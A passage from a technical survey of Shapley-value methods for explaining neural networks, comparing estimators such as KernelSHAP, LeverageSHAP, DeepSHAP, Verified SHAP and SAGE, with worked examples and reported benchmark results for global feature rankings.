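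Neither result establishes how many coalitions are enough. Musco and Witter (2024) established this for LeverageSHAP, a modified version of KernelSHAP, in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. In a regression, the leverage of a data point measures how strongly it can pull the fit towards itself, and sampling in proportion to leverage is a standard way to approximate a large regression with a small one. Computing leverage normally requires the whole data set, which here would have 2^n − 2 rows, but Musco and Witter proved that the leverage of a coalition S is 1/C(n, |S|).

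LeverageSHAP picks a coalition size between 1 and n − 1, with all sizes equally likely, then picks a random coalition of that size and its complement. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often. With 20 features, it draws coalitions of one feature about five times as often as coalitions of ten. LeverageSHAP adjusts the regression weights to account for this difference in sampling.

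The guarantee is that roughly n·log n + n/ε evaluations are enough, with high probability, for a fit whose squared error is at most 1 + ε times that of the true Shapley values. Musco and Witter derive from this a bound on the scores themselves:

‖estimate − φ‖² ≤ ε · γ · ‖φ‖²

where ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared scores and γ measures how badly an additive formula fits v. For a network without interactions γ is 0, and for the three-feature network it is 1/3. The exact γ of a large network depends on all its coalitions, so the bound is better at explaining when the method works than at certifying a particular result. It also limits the total error over all features. Guaranteeing each score to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard.

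In tests on eight data sets, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP. On census income data, for example, with ten evaluations per feature, the squared error relative to ‖φ‖² averaged 0.004 for LeverageSHAP, 0.010 for the package's KernelSHAP and 0.060 for KernelSHAP without the package's refinements. Most of the gain over the basic method therefore comes from refinements the package already has. The tests used ensembles of decision trees, because exact scores for those are quick to compute.

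### Correcting a better approximation

KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP both approximate v with an additive formula. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replace this formula with a more flexible model and then correct its mistakes. In TreeMSR, the more ambitious of their two methods, the steps are:

1. Evaluate v on a sample of coalitions.
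2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees, g, that predicts v(S) from the list of features present.
3. Compute the exact Shapley values of g with a fast tree algorithm.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the remainder v − g by sampling, and add them to the scores from step 3.

The linearity axiom justifies the addition in step 4, since v is the sum of g and v − g. A sampling estimate for v would be noisy, but when g fits well, v − g is small and so is the noise in its estimate. To avoid bias, Witter and colleagues divide the coalitions into ten parts, fit g on nine and correct it on the tenth, and repeat for each part. The simpler method, LinearMSR, uses an additive g and gives nearly the same results as LeverageSHAP.

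On eight data sets, with 40 evaluations per feature, TreeMSR's average squared error was 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 11 times lower than permutation sampling's. Squaring exaggerates these differences. TreeMSR's typical error was roughly 1% of the overall size of the scores, compared with roughly 4% for permutation sampling. Errors of this size can still reverse the ranking of two features with similar scores.

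With few evaluations, the trees fit badly and TreeMSR does worse than KernelSHAP. The results on larger data sets may also carry over poorly to neural networks. For data sets with fewer than 30 features, Witter and colleagues explained networks and found the true scores by enumeration. For larger ones they explained random forests, which are made of decision trees, so those tests probably favour a method that fits trees.

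### Going backwards through the layers

All the methods so far treat the network as a black box. An analyst who has the weights can use them to avoid sampling coalitions.

DeepSHAP, which also comes from the paper by Lundberg and Lee, is based on DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's run on the input x with its run on a reference input r and traces the difference in output back to the features. DeepSHAP works as follows:

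1. Run the network on x and on r, and record the value of every unit in both runs.
2. Divide the network into small components, such as a single weighted sum or a single ReLU. For each input of a component, compute its Shapley value within that component, and divide by the difference in that input between the two runs. The result is a multiplier.
3. Multiply the multipliers along every path from the output back to a feature, and add up the paths.
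4. Multiply each feature's total by xᵢ − rᵢ to get its score.

The Shapley values in step 2 are easy to find. In a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. A ReLU has only one input, so that input gets credit for the whole change. Lundberg and Lee use the average input as r, while the SHAP package averages the scores over the background sample.

In the three-feature network with r = (0, 0, 0), the sum x2 + x3 − 1 goes from −1 to 1, and the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 1. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore 1/2. The weights of x2 and x3 are both 1, so each scores 0.5, which is correct.

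DeepSHAP can also go wrong in a network this small. Suppose we replace the hidden unit with ReLU(2·x2 + x3 − 2). The unit still outputs 1 when x2 and x3 are both 1, and 0 when either is 0. All eight coalition values stay the same, so the Shapley values of x2 and x3 are still 0.5 each. But the sum inside the ReLU now goes from −2 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3, and DeepSHAP gives 2/3 to x2 and 1/3 to x3. It ranks x2 above x3 even though they matter equally. The two scores still sum to 1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake.

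The error arises because the method combines the Shapley values of the network's components as if the network were linear between them. The result is exact for a linear network, but for other networks it is an approximation whose error on a given input is unknown, and more computing time doesn't improve it. The method is fast because it needs about one forward and one backward pass for each background row, however many features there are.

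### Integrated and expected gradients

Integrated gradients also compares x with a baseline b, but it moves all the features from one to the other together, along a straight line. At each point on the line, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ gives the rate at which the output changes with feature i. The score adds up these rates:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ( b + t·(x − b) ) dt

In practice, software averages the gradient over a few dozen to a few hundred points on the line, and each point takes one forward and one backward pass. The scores sum to f(x) − f(b), apart from the numerical error of averaging over finitely many points.

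The method corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule to games with a continuum of tiny players. Shapley's original rule adds each feature all at once. Here, each feature is split into many small increments, and the increments of all features arrive in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction t of every feature has arrived, so the path is a straight line.

Shapley values can differ from the scores obtained by integrating gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Take f = x1·x2², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Changing either feature alone leaves f at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. Along the line, x1 and x2 both equal t, which runs from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x1 is x2² = t², and its integral is 1/3. The derivative with respect to x2 is 2·x1·x2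 = 2t², and its integral is 2/3.

Another formula for the Shapley value, based on the multilinear extension, shows where the difference comes from. If each feature is present independently with its own probability, the average value of the resulting coalition is a function of these probabilities. The Shapley value of feature i is the integral of this function's partial derivative with respect to the i-th probability, as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* tests this formula as a sampling method.

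In the example, the average value is p1·p2, because x2² equals x2 when x2 can only be 0 or 1. Both derivatives equal t, so both integrals are 1/2. Integrated gradients does the same calculation with f itself in place of the average, so it depends on the network's behavior between the baseline and the input, while the Shapley value depends only on inputs where each feature is fully present or fully missing. The two methods agree for x1·x2, which is the same function as its average. For the altered hidden unit, integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, as DeepSHAP does.

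Neither division of credit is a mistake, but integrated gradients doesn't estimate Shapley values. Adding more points on the line brings its scores closer to 1/3 and 2/3.

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over a background sample, so it doesn't need a single baseline. For each gradient evaluation, it draws a random background row and a random point on the line from that row to the input x. One set of samples therefore estimates both the average over the background and the average along the path. The method is the continuous counterpart of SHAP with the marginal value function.

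### Training a network to produce the scores

A global ranking may need scores for thousands of inputs, and the methods above compute each input's scores from scratch. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a second network, the explainer, that takes an input x and returns all n scores in a single pass.

The training uses KernelSHAP's regression. At each step, the procedure picks an input from the training data, draws a coalition S with probability proportional to w, and evaluates v(S) with the original network. It then adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce

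[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

where φᵢ(x) is the explainer's current output for feature i and the sum runs over the features in S. The outputs must also satisfy the efficiency constraint. No step requires a true Shapley value as a target. For any fixed x, the Shapley values minimise the average of this error over coalitions, so a sufficiently flexible explainer with enough training would return them for every input.

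Using an explainer shifts computation from explanation to training. Each training step requires a coalition value, which takes a lot of computation with a large background sample, but much less with a network like Frye and colleagues' g, which predicts v(S) in one run. If the original network changes, the explainer needs retraining.

The main weakness of a trained explainer is that its error on a particular input has no guaranteed bound. It uses the same finite set of parameters for every input, so it may do badly on unusual ones. Errors from permutation sampling are independent across inputs, so averaging over the explained sample reduces them. But a trained explainer can underestimate the same feature's importance for a whole class of inputs, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

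Later methods get scores in one pass by restricting the form of a model. InstaSHAP fits an additive model, a sum of functions that each depend on only a few features. The model's Shapley values follow directly, because each function's contribution divides equally among its features, but the model misses any interaction that its functions don't include. HarsanyiNet applies a similar idea to the network itself. Its architecture yields its own Shapley values in a single forward pass, so it doesn't help an analyst explain an ordinary network that is already trained.

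### Exact values by branch and bound

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) showed how to compute exact Shapley values for ordinary networks without visiting every coalition. They borrowed techniques from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output for every input in a region, for example that no small change to an image can alter the label the network assigns it.

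The algorithm works with groups of coalitions, called branches. A branch specifies that some features are present and some are missing, and leaves the rest undecided. To find the score of feature i, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a single branch in which every other feature is undecided. It contains all the coalitions that i can join.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on what i adds to any coalition in the branch. To do this, let a number between 0 and 1 stand for the presence of each undecided feature, and carry the resulting ranges through the network layer by layer.
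3. Multiply both bounds by the total Shapley weight of the branch. If the branch has s decided features, r of them present, this weight is 1 / [ (s + 1) · C(s, r) ].
4. Add up the results over all branches. The two sums are a lower and an upper bound on the score.
5. Pick the branches that contribute most to the gap between the sums. Split each one on an undecided feature, so that one half has the feature present and the other has it missing.
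6. Repeat from step 2, setting aside every branch whose two bounds are equal, until the gap is small enough or zero.

The three-feature network shows how this saves work. To score x2, the algorithm starts with x1 and x3 undecided. The term 2·x1 cancels because it is the same with and without x2. Adding x2 changes the hidden unit's output from 0 to x3, which is between 0 and 1, so the score must be too. The algorithm then splits on x3. Adding x2 contributes 0 if x3 is missing and 1 if x3 is present. Each branch has a weight of 1/2, so the score is exactly 0.5. The algorithm never has to split on x1. With 50 more features that interacted with neither x2 nor x3, it would still need only two branches.

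In general, a branch is finished once the bounds show that i adds the same amount to every coalition in it. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a branch that lies within one linear piece is finished immediately. In the worst case, the algorithm still has to split until each branch holds one coalition, as the hardness results imply. The actual software bounds v(S) rather than the contribution of one feature, so it can use the same branches for every feature. It processes thousands of branches in parallel.

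Boetius and colleagues tested a small convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and explained the network's score for the class "4", with zero as the baseline. The algorithm computed the exact Shapley values of all 64 patches in 34 seconds. After 25 seconds, its bounds on the values already showed the main pattern.

This was probably an easy case for its size. Boetius and colleagues attribute the speed to the value function being constant across many coalitions. MNIST digits are white on a black background whose pixels have the value zero, so removing an all-black patch changes nothing.

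The tests on tables of data were harder, because they used the marginal value function with 100 background rows. For each data set, Boetius and colleagues explained ten inputs and compared the algorithm with the SHAP package's enumeration of all coalitions. They stopped any run after 600 seconds. The median times were:

| Data set | Features | Enumeration | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
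|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | out of memory | 37 s | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached |
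| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

Enumeration was faster than Verified SHAP for up to 20 features but ran out of memory with more. Verified SHAP computed exact values for up to 2^25 coalitions and bounds for up to 2^60.

"Within 10%" means that each score differs from the midpoint of its bounds by at most a tenth of the network's output. This is quite loose for ranking features. If two features have bounds that wide, their order is certain only when the midpoints differ by more than a fifth of the output, and with 60 features many scores are likely to be much smaller than that. Bounds within 1% would be more useful, but the algorithm did not reach them on the annealing or sonar data in the time allowed.

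The algorithm failed to produce tight bounds on three other data sets: hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). The difficulty depends on how irregularly the network's output changes across coalitions. Neither the number of features nor the size of the network explains the failures, since the hepatitis network had only two hidden layers of eight units each. The width of the first bounds is a good early sign of difficulty, because it correlates strongly (0.96 on logarithmic scales) with the number of branches the algorithm eventually needs.

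Network size had a milder effect. On the mushroom data, running time grew in proportion to the number of parameters in tests with up to 32,768 hidden units. The type of unit mattered more. Computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a tanh network, whose units are curved everywhere. All these networks are tiny by current standards.

### How accurate are the estimators?

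With exact values, researchers can also test the estimators on networks with too many features for enumeration. Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as it had been in earlier tests on trees and smaller problems. LinearMSR closely matched LeverageSHAP. TreeMSR's performance varied a lot between data sets, which supports the suspicion that tests on random forests had overstated its performance. LeverageSHAP therefore looks like the safer choice for a neural network.

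Neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR reached the accuracy of Verified SHAP on the mushroom, credit default and automobile data, even with as many samples as would fit in 48 gigabytes of GPU memory.

A hundred repetitions of KernelSHAP on the mushroom data took 346 seconds, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds. Boetius and colleagues count all the repetitions because a single run doesn't show how large its error may be. But one run took only about three and a half seconds, and ten would give a reasonable idea of the spread. An analyst who can accept a small error has little reason to compute exact values.

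### Cost, guarantee and access

The table compares the methods for a single input. "Outputs" means that the analyst only needs to be able to run the network.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | outputs | 2^n coalition values | exact |
| Permutation sampling | outputs | n + 1 coalition values per order | right on average; error shrinks as 1/√m |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | as many coalition values as the analyst chooses | converges to the Shapley values |
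| LeverageSHAP | outputs | about n·log n coalition values | probable error bound, looser with strong interactions |
| TreeMSR | outputs | as for KernelSHAP, plus fitting the trees | right on average |
| DeepSHAP | weights | about two passes per background row | correct total only |
| Integrated or expected gradients | gradients | tens to hundreds of gradients | converges to the Aumann–Shapley value |
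| FastSHAP | outputs, many training inputs | one pass, after long training | none for a given input |
| Verified SHAP | weights | seconds to minutes for small networks, exponential at worst | proven bounds, eventually exact |

The computing time per input often determines which method is practical for a global ranking. At 316 seconds each, exact scores for 1,000 inputs from the automobile data would take more than three and a half days. It makes more sense to compute exact values for a few inputs and use them to check a faster method before running it on the rest.

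## From single predictions to a global ranking

Running one of these methods on every input in the explained sample gives a table of SHAP values, with one row per input and one column per feature. A global ranking requires a single number per feature. An analyst can get one by summarising each column of the table, or can instead define one game for the whole data set. These approaches can rank a network's features differently, even when every Shapley value is exact.

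### Summarising SHAP values

Let the explained sample contain N inputs, and let φᵢ(x) be the SHAP value of feature i at input x. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the two most common summaries are

mean absolute SHAP = (1/N) · Σ |φᵢ(x)|

mean squared SHAP = (1/N) · Σ φᵢ(x)²

where the sums run over the N inputs. Both discard the sign of each SHAP value.

The signed mean, (1/N) · Σ φᵢ(x), usually can't rank features. A marginal SHAP value for an input x averages the scores for changing each background row b into x, and each score is exactly minus the score for changing x into b. If the explained sample is also the background sample, every pair of rows occurs in both directions, so every feature's signed mean is 0. The signed mean is useful when the explained sample is a subgroup and the background is the whole population, because it then measures how much each feature raises or lowers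 the subgroup's average prediction.

Mean absolute and mean squared SHAP can rank features differently when one has a large but rare effect. Suppose the output is 0.1·a + 4·b, where a is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and b is 1 for one person in a hundred and 0 for everyone else. If a and b are independent, the SHAP value of a is always 0.1 or −0.1, while that of b is 3.96 when b is 1 and −0.04 when b is 0. Mean absolute SHAP ranks a above b, with 0.100 against 0.079, but mean squared SHAP ranks b far above a, with 0.158 against 0.010.

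The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* acknowledges that the plot's default order, by mean absolute SHAP value, favours broad average impact over rare but large effects. It suggests sorting by the largest absolute SHAP value to find features that matter a lot to individual people. This second order depends on a single input per feature, so one odd data point can change it.

Taking absolute values also makes estimation errors harder to remove. If a feature's true SHAP value is 0 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the average absolute estimate is about 0.80·s. Only more accurate SHAP values bring this average closer to 0, while explaining more inputs just reduces its random variation. Noise therefore inflates the scores of unimportant features most and can reorder the bottom of a ranking.

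### Dividing the network's performance

SAGE uses the correct labels as well as the network's outputs. Let Y be the label and ℓ a loss function, such as the squared difference between prediction and label. Covert and colleagues define the value of a coalition as

v(S) = E[ ℓ(f_∅, Y) ] − E[ ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y) ]

Here f_S is the network's average output when only the features in S are present, and f_∅ is its average output over all the data. The value of S is therefore how much the features in S reduce the loss compared with always predicting the average. The Shapley values of this game are the SAGE values. They sum to the whole network's improvement over that constant prediction, and a feature that makes predictions worse can get a negative score.

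A small example shows how SAGE differs from mean absolute SHAP. Suppose the network computes f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables, and the correct label is x1. The network has learned to use x2, which is noise for this task.

The SHAP values at any input are simply x1 and x2. A standard normal number has an average size of √(2/π), so both features have a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.80 and the ranking is a tie. For SAGE with squared loss, the coalitions have these values:

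| Features present | Network's average output | Average squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | x2 | 2 | −1 |
| x1, x2 | x1 + x2 | 1 | 0 |

In either order, adding x1 reduces the error by 1 and adding x2 increases it by 1, so their SAGE values are +1 and −1. These sum to 0 because the network does no better than a constant prediction of 0.

x2 moves the output as much as x1 does, so the tie in mean absolute SHAP is correct. But an engineer who used that ranking to choose features would have no reason to drop the one that ruins the predictions.

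### The SAGE algorithm and its tests

By the linearity axiom, a feature's SAGE value is the average of its Shapley values for the loss on each example. Computing all of those accurately would take a very long time. The SAGE algorithm goes straight for the average:

1. Draw a random example (x, y) from the data and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the network's average output as the prediction, and compute its loss against y.
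3. Give the next feature in the order its value from x. Draw m sets of values for the features that are still missing, run the network on each set, and average the m outputs.
4. Compute the loss of this average against y. Credit the feature with the reduction in loss since the previous step, which is negative if the loss has gone up.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every feature is present.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new examples and orders, and average each feature's credits.
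7. Stop when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

One random order gives a very poor explanation of one example, but the average over thousands of examples can still be accurate if the estimates keep their signs, because positive and negative errors then cancel. Covert and colleagues found that averaging separate SHAP explanations of the loss took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations as this approach. They required each explanation to be accurate, and they acknowledge that a looser requirement would have narrowed the gap.

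Their 2020 experiments used five data sets but only one neural network, an MNIST digit classifier with two hidden layers. They mainly tested whether a feature set's total score predicts how well a new model performs with only those features. For each data set, they drew between 1,500 and 5,000 random feature sets, trained a new model on each, and correlated performance with the total score.

SAGE had the highest correlation on three of the data sets and was close to the best on the other two, but its correlation was never more than 0.003 above that of a permutation test, which shuffles one feature's values at a time and measures how much worse the model performs. On the bank marketing data, for instance, the two correlations were 0.994 and 0.992. On MNIST both were only about 0.49, so adding up pixel scores predicted only moderately well how useful a set of pixels would be to the model. These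 results give little reason to prefer SAGE to the much simpler permutation test.

In a test of pixel selection, networks trained on SAGE's top-ranked pixels were more accurate than networks trained on the top pixels from the other methods, although scoring each pixel on its own was better at identifying useless pixels. None of these comparisons included mean absolute SHAP, the usual ranking method, so they don't establish that SAGE's ranking is better.

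Covert and colleagues also tested whether SAGE can locate corrupted data. They shifted the month by one in the bank's test data, and in other versions they converted call durations from minutes to seconds or hours. The model's accuracy fell each time, and comparing the SAGE values with those from clean data identified the altered feature.

SAGE can give useless features high scores when it is computed on training data, because a network that has memorised noise looks accurate on those examples. Covert and colleagues computed their scores on held-out test data.

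*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that SAGE can credit a feature the network ignores if that feature correlates with one the network uses. Removing the ignored feature wouldn't reduce performance, so the credit contradicts what SAGE is meant to measure, which is how much a feature contributes to the model's predictions. The objection is sound for the conditional version of SAGE, but not for the marginal version that Covert and colleagues ran, where an ignored feature always scores 0.

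### Dividing the variance of the output

Engineers had a similar tool before SAGE. They often need to know which uncertain inputs are responsible for the uncertainty in a simulation's result, and they measure uncertainty by variance. The value function is

v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] )

which is the part of the output's variance that the features in S explain. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, a paper from 2016, named the resulting scores Shapley effects. They sum to the variance of the output, and computing them requires no labels.

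Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, explain the advantage of Shapley effects over an older way of dividing variance. With dependent inputs, the older method can give negative importance to an input that affects the output, ranking it below an input that the function ignores, which scores 0. Shapley effects are never negative, because knowing more inputs can't reduce the variance explained.

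Shapley effects can still give credit to an input that the function ignores. For the correlated pair with f = x1, Owen and Prieur's formula gives x2 a score of ρ²/2 and x1 the rest. With ρ = 0.9, x2 gets about 0.41 of a total variance of 1. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this among the method's drawbacks. The same objection applies to conditional SAGE, because conditional SAGE with squared loss gives the Shapley effects when the network's own output replaces the label.

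*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls this quantity conditional SAGE, so a reader who sees that name should check whether the calculation used real labels. Scores computed without labels can't be used to tell useful features from harmful ones.

Shapley effects are closely related to mean squared SHAP values. The two are equal when the features are independent and the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, but they differ when features interact. For example, if f = x1·x2 and the features are independent and standard normal, the output variance is 1. The Shapley effects are 1/2 each, while the mean squared SHAP values are 1/4 each and add up to only half of the variance.

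### Dividing the best attainable performance

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define v(S) as the best performance that any model could achieve with only the features in S, so the definition does not involve the trained network. The Shapley values of this game are called the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM). The analyst chooses the performance measure, such as accuracy or R² (the share of the label's variance that a model explains).

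The best possible model for each coalition is unknown, so the method trains a new model on each distinct coalition it samples. It draws the coalitions at random, with weights that favour very small and very large ones, and measures each model's performance on held-out data. It then computes the scores with a weighted regression like the one in KernelSHAP. The method also provides confidence intervals.

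Williamson and Feng applied their method to 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features to find which measurements help predict death in hospital. They ran it once with boosted decision trees and once with small groups of neural networks. Because the weights are concentrated on so few coalition sizes, each analysis needed models for only 119 distinct coalitions. Each took two hours, compared with about 20 hours for KernelSHAP.

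The rankings from trees and networks agreed more under SPVIM than under mean absolute SHAP. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.71 for SPVIM and 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP. This means the two SPVIM rankings put about 86% of feature pairs in the same order, compared with about 69% for the two SHAP rankings.

Williamson and Feng conclude that mean absolute SHAP is a poor substitute for SPVIM, and on this evidence they are right. But the low agreement isn't necessarily a fault in the SHAP rankings. Trees and networks can reach similar accuracy using different features, and when they do, a score meant to describe each model should differ between them. Some of the disagreement may also come from the software, since the tree models and the networks needed different SHAP estimators.

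### Choosing a score

Applying every score to the example f = x1 + x2, where the label is x1, gives:

| Score | What it measures | Needs labels | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | typical size of a feature's effect on the output | no | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared SHAP | the same, with more weight on large effects | no | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley effects | share of the output's variance | no | 1 | 1 |
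| SAGE (squared loss) | contribution to the network's performance | yes | 1 | −1 |
| SPVIM (R²) | contribution to the best attainable performance | yes | 1 | 0 |

Mean absolute SHAP, mean squared SHAP and Shapley effects can show which features move the network's output. SAGE can show which features help the network predict, and SPVIM can show which are informative in the data. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model responds to an applicant's age needs a score based on the output, whether or not age makes the model more accurate. SPVIM is more useful to a hospital deciding which measurements to collect, because the hospital may not keep the current network.

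Some of these distinctions vanish for a network that predicts as well as possible. Covert and colleagues show that with squared loss and the conditional value function, the SAGE values of an ideal predictor equal its Shapley effects. They also equal the Shapley values of the best attainable performance. In the example, x2 scores −1 in one case and 0 in the other only because the network uses it when it shouldn't.

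None of the scores is automatically a good rule for choosing a set of features, which Sarpong and Commey stress is a separate decision. Duplicate features show why. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1, and x3 is independent of both. Either copy alone explains 1.00 units of the label's variance, as do both together, and x3 explains another 0.36. The Shapley values are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.36, so keeping the top two features means keeping x1 and x2, which together explain 1.00. Keeping x1 and x3 would explain 1.36.

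### What the average hides

Mean absolute SHAP does not show whether larger values of a feature raise or lower the output. There may be no single direction, because the same feature can raise the output for some people and lower it for others. *φ-Table* (2025) therefore uses mean absolute SHAP only to select features, then fits a separate regression to describe the direction of their effects.

SAGE keeps the sign, so gains and losses can cancel. A feature that improves predictions for one hospital and worsens them for another can score close to 0. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) demonstrates the problem with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a plot over time of one room feature's Shapley values for the loss clearly showed when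 it began.

Summary plots, introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), show much of what a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values leaves out. Each feature has a row, and each input is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position gives the SHAP value and its colour gives the feature's own value, so the reader can see the size, frequency and direction of the feature's effects.

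*Explainable AI for Trees* includes such a plot for a model of mortality among 14,407 people in a US health survey. Many medical measurements have a long tail of dots on the right, where the model predicts a higher risk. There are no long tails on the left, because an extreme test result can greatly increase the predicted risk but rarely reduces it by much. Some of the measurements with long tails have a low global score because they hardly affect the prediction for most people, even though they dominate it for a few.

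A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the mortality model, the dots for people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 lie at different heights because that reading increased the predicted risk more for younger people. This vertical spread is a sign that the feature interacts with others. These examples used decision trees, but the plots work the same way for a neural network because they need only a table of SHAP values.

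Plots become unwieldy with hundreds of features, and summary numbers can partly replace them. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score AI chatbots' answers, reports two such numbers alongside mean absolute SHAP. One is the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values, which indicates the direction of the feature's effect. The other is the harmonic mean of a feature's ranks across individual inputs, which favours features that sometimes rank first. A feature that ranks first for 10% of inputs and tenth for the rest has a harmonic mean rank of 5.3, which puts it ahead of one that always ranks sixth.

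### Probabilities or log-odds

A binary classifier usually computes a log-odds score, log(p/(1 − p)), and converts it to a probability p in its last step. An analyst can compute SHAP values for the score, the probability, or the final yes-or-no decision. Converting the score to a probability never changes which of two inputs has the higher output, but it can change the ranking of features.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. In one simulation of a million inputs, the first feature had twice the mean absolute SHAP of the second on the log-odds scale. The ratio was 2.19 for probabilities and 2.28 for decisions. The first feature therefore ranked higher globally in all three cases, but for 3.5% of the inputs, the feature that mattered more on the log-odds scale mattered less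 on the probability scale. For 6.5%, a SHAP value had opposite signs on these two scales.

The global ranking can also depend on whether SHAP values are computed for the log-odds or the probability. Suppose the log-odds are a + 10·b, where a is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and b is 1 for one person in ten and 0 for everyone else. If a and b are independent, the mean absolute SHAP values on the log-odds scale are 1.0 for a and 1.8 for b, so b ranks first. On the probability scale they are about 0.21 and 0.09, so a ranks first. Halving b's coefficient to 5 would halve its mean absolute SHAP value on the log-odds scale but hardly change it on the probability scale, because the probability is already above 0.999 when b is 1.

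Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people use. A bank that estimates its expected losses should explain the probability of default, and a bank that only accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision. This advice is sensible, but SHAP values for a decision jump at the threshold, so two almost identical applicants can get very different explanations.

A published ranking should at least state its scale. For example, *Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients*, a study of people with sepsis and kidney injury, ranks clinical measurements by mean absolute SHAP and states that all its values are in log-odds.

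## Ranking concepts, neurons and attention heads

The rankings so far depend on a feature meaning the same thing in every input. This is true of a table of patient records, where one column holds every patient's blood pressure. But a pixel in the middle of a photograph may show a dog's ear in one image and sky in the next, and the fifth word also varies from sentence to sentence. Averaging SHAP values at one position over thousands of such inputs shows little more than how much that position matters.

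To explain a network globally, one can choose players that keep the same role from one input to the next, usually parts of the network itself. The value function then measures the network's performance over a whole data set when only some of those parts are working. The resulting Shapley values are global from the start, like SAGE values.

### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied this idea to image classifiers. The players are filters, small pattern detectors that a network slides across the image. Inception-v3, a network that recognises everyday objects, has 17,216 of them before its final layer. The value of a coalition is the network's accuracy, without retraining, when every filter outside the coalition outputs a constant, its average over a set of images.

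Permutation sampling would need 17,216 evaluations for every random order, so Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts:

1. Start with the intact network, remove the filters one at a time in random order, and record each change in accuracy.
2. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and credit the remaining filters with 0 for this order.
3. Update each filter's average score and its confidence interval.
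4. In later orders, measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-highest score, with a small tolerance. Stop when there are none left.

Step 4 treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing which slot machine to try next. It spends computation only on filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, this reduced the number of samples to 8.7% of what plain permutation sampling needed, and stopping early saved roughly another factor of ten. Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

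The scores mostly describe a filter's role in a nearly intact network. Inception-v3 stops working after losing about 10% of its filters at random, so a filter can receive credit only when it is among roughly the first tenth removed. Only the highest scores are informative, because the scores sum to roughly the network's accuracy and so average about 0.00004, less than half the tolerance of 0.0001.

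On images not used in the scoring, removing the ten highest-ranked filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because there are 17,216 filters. Neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons, is a better comparison. Removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value reduced accuracy to chance, while ranking by conductance required removing about twice as many.

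The same method can measure other things if the value function is changed. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of a network that classifies faces by gender, based on how much each filter contributed to accuracy on a set of faces balanced by race and gender. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised the network's accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. They also scored Inception-v3's filters by how much they helped an attacker who makes tiny changes to images. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for accuracy, so a filter's importance depends on the task being measured.

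### ConceptSHAP

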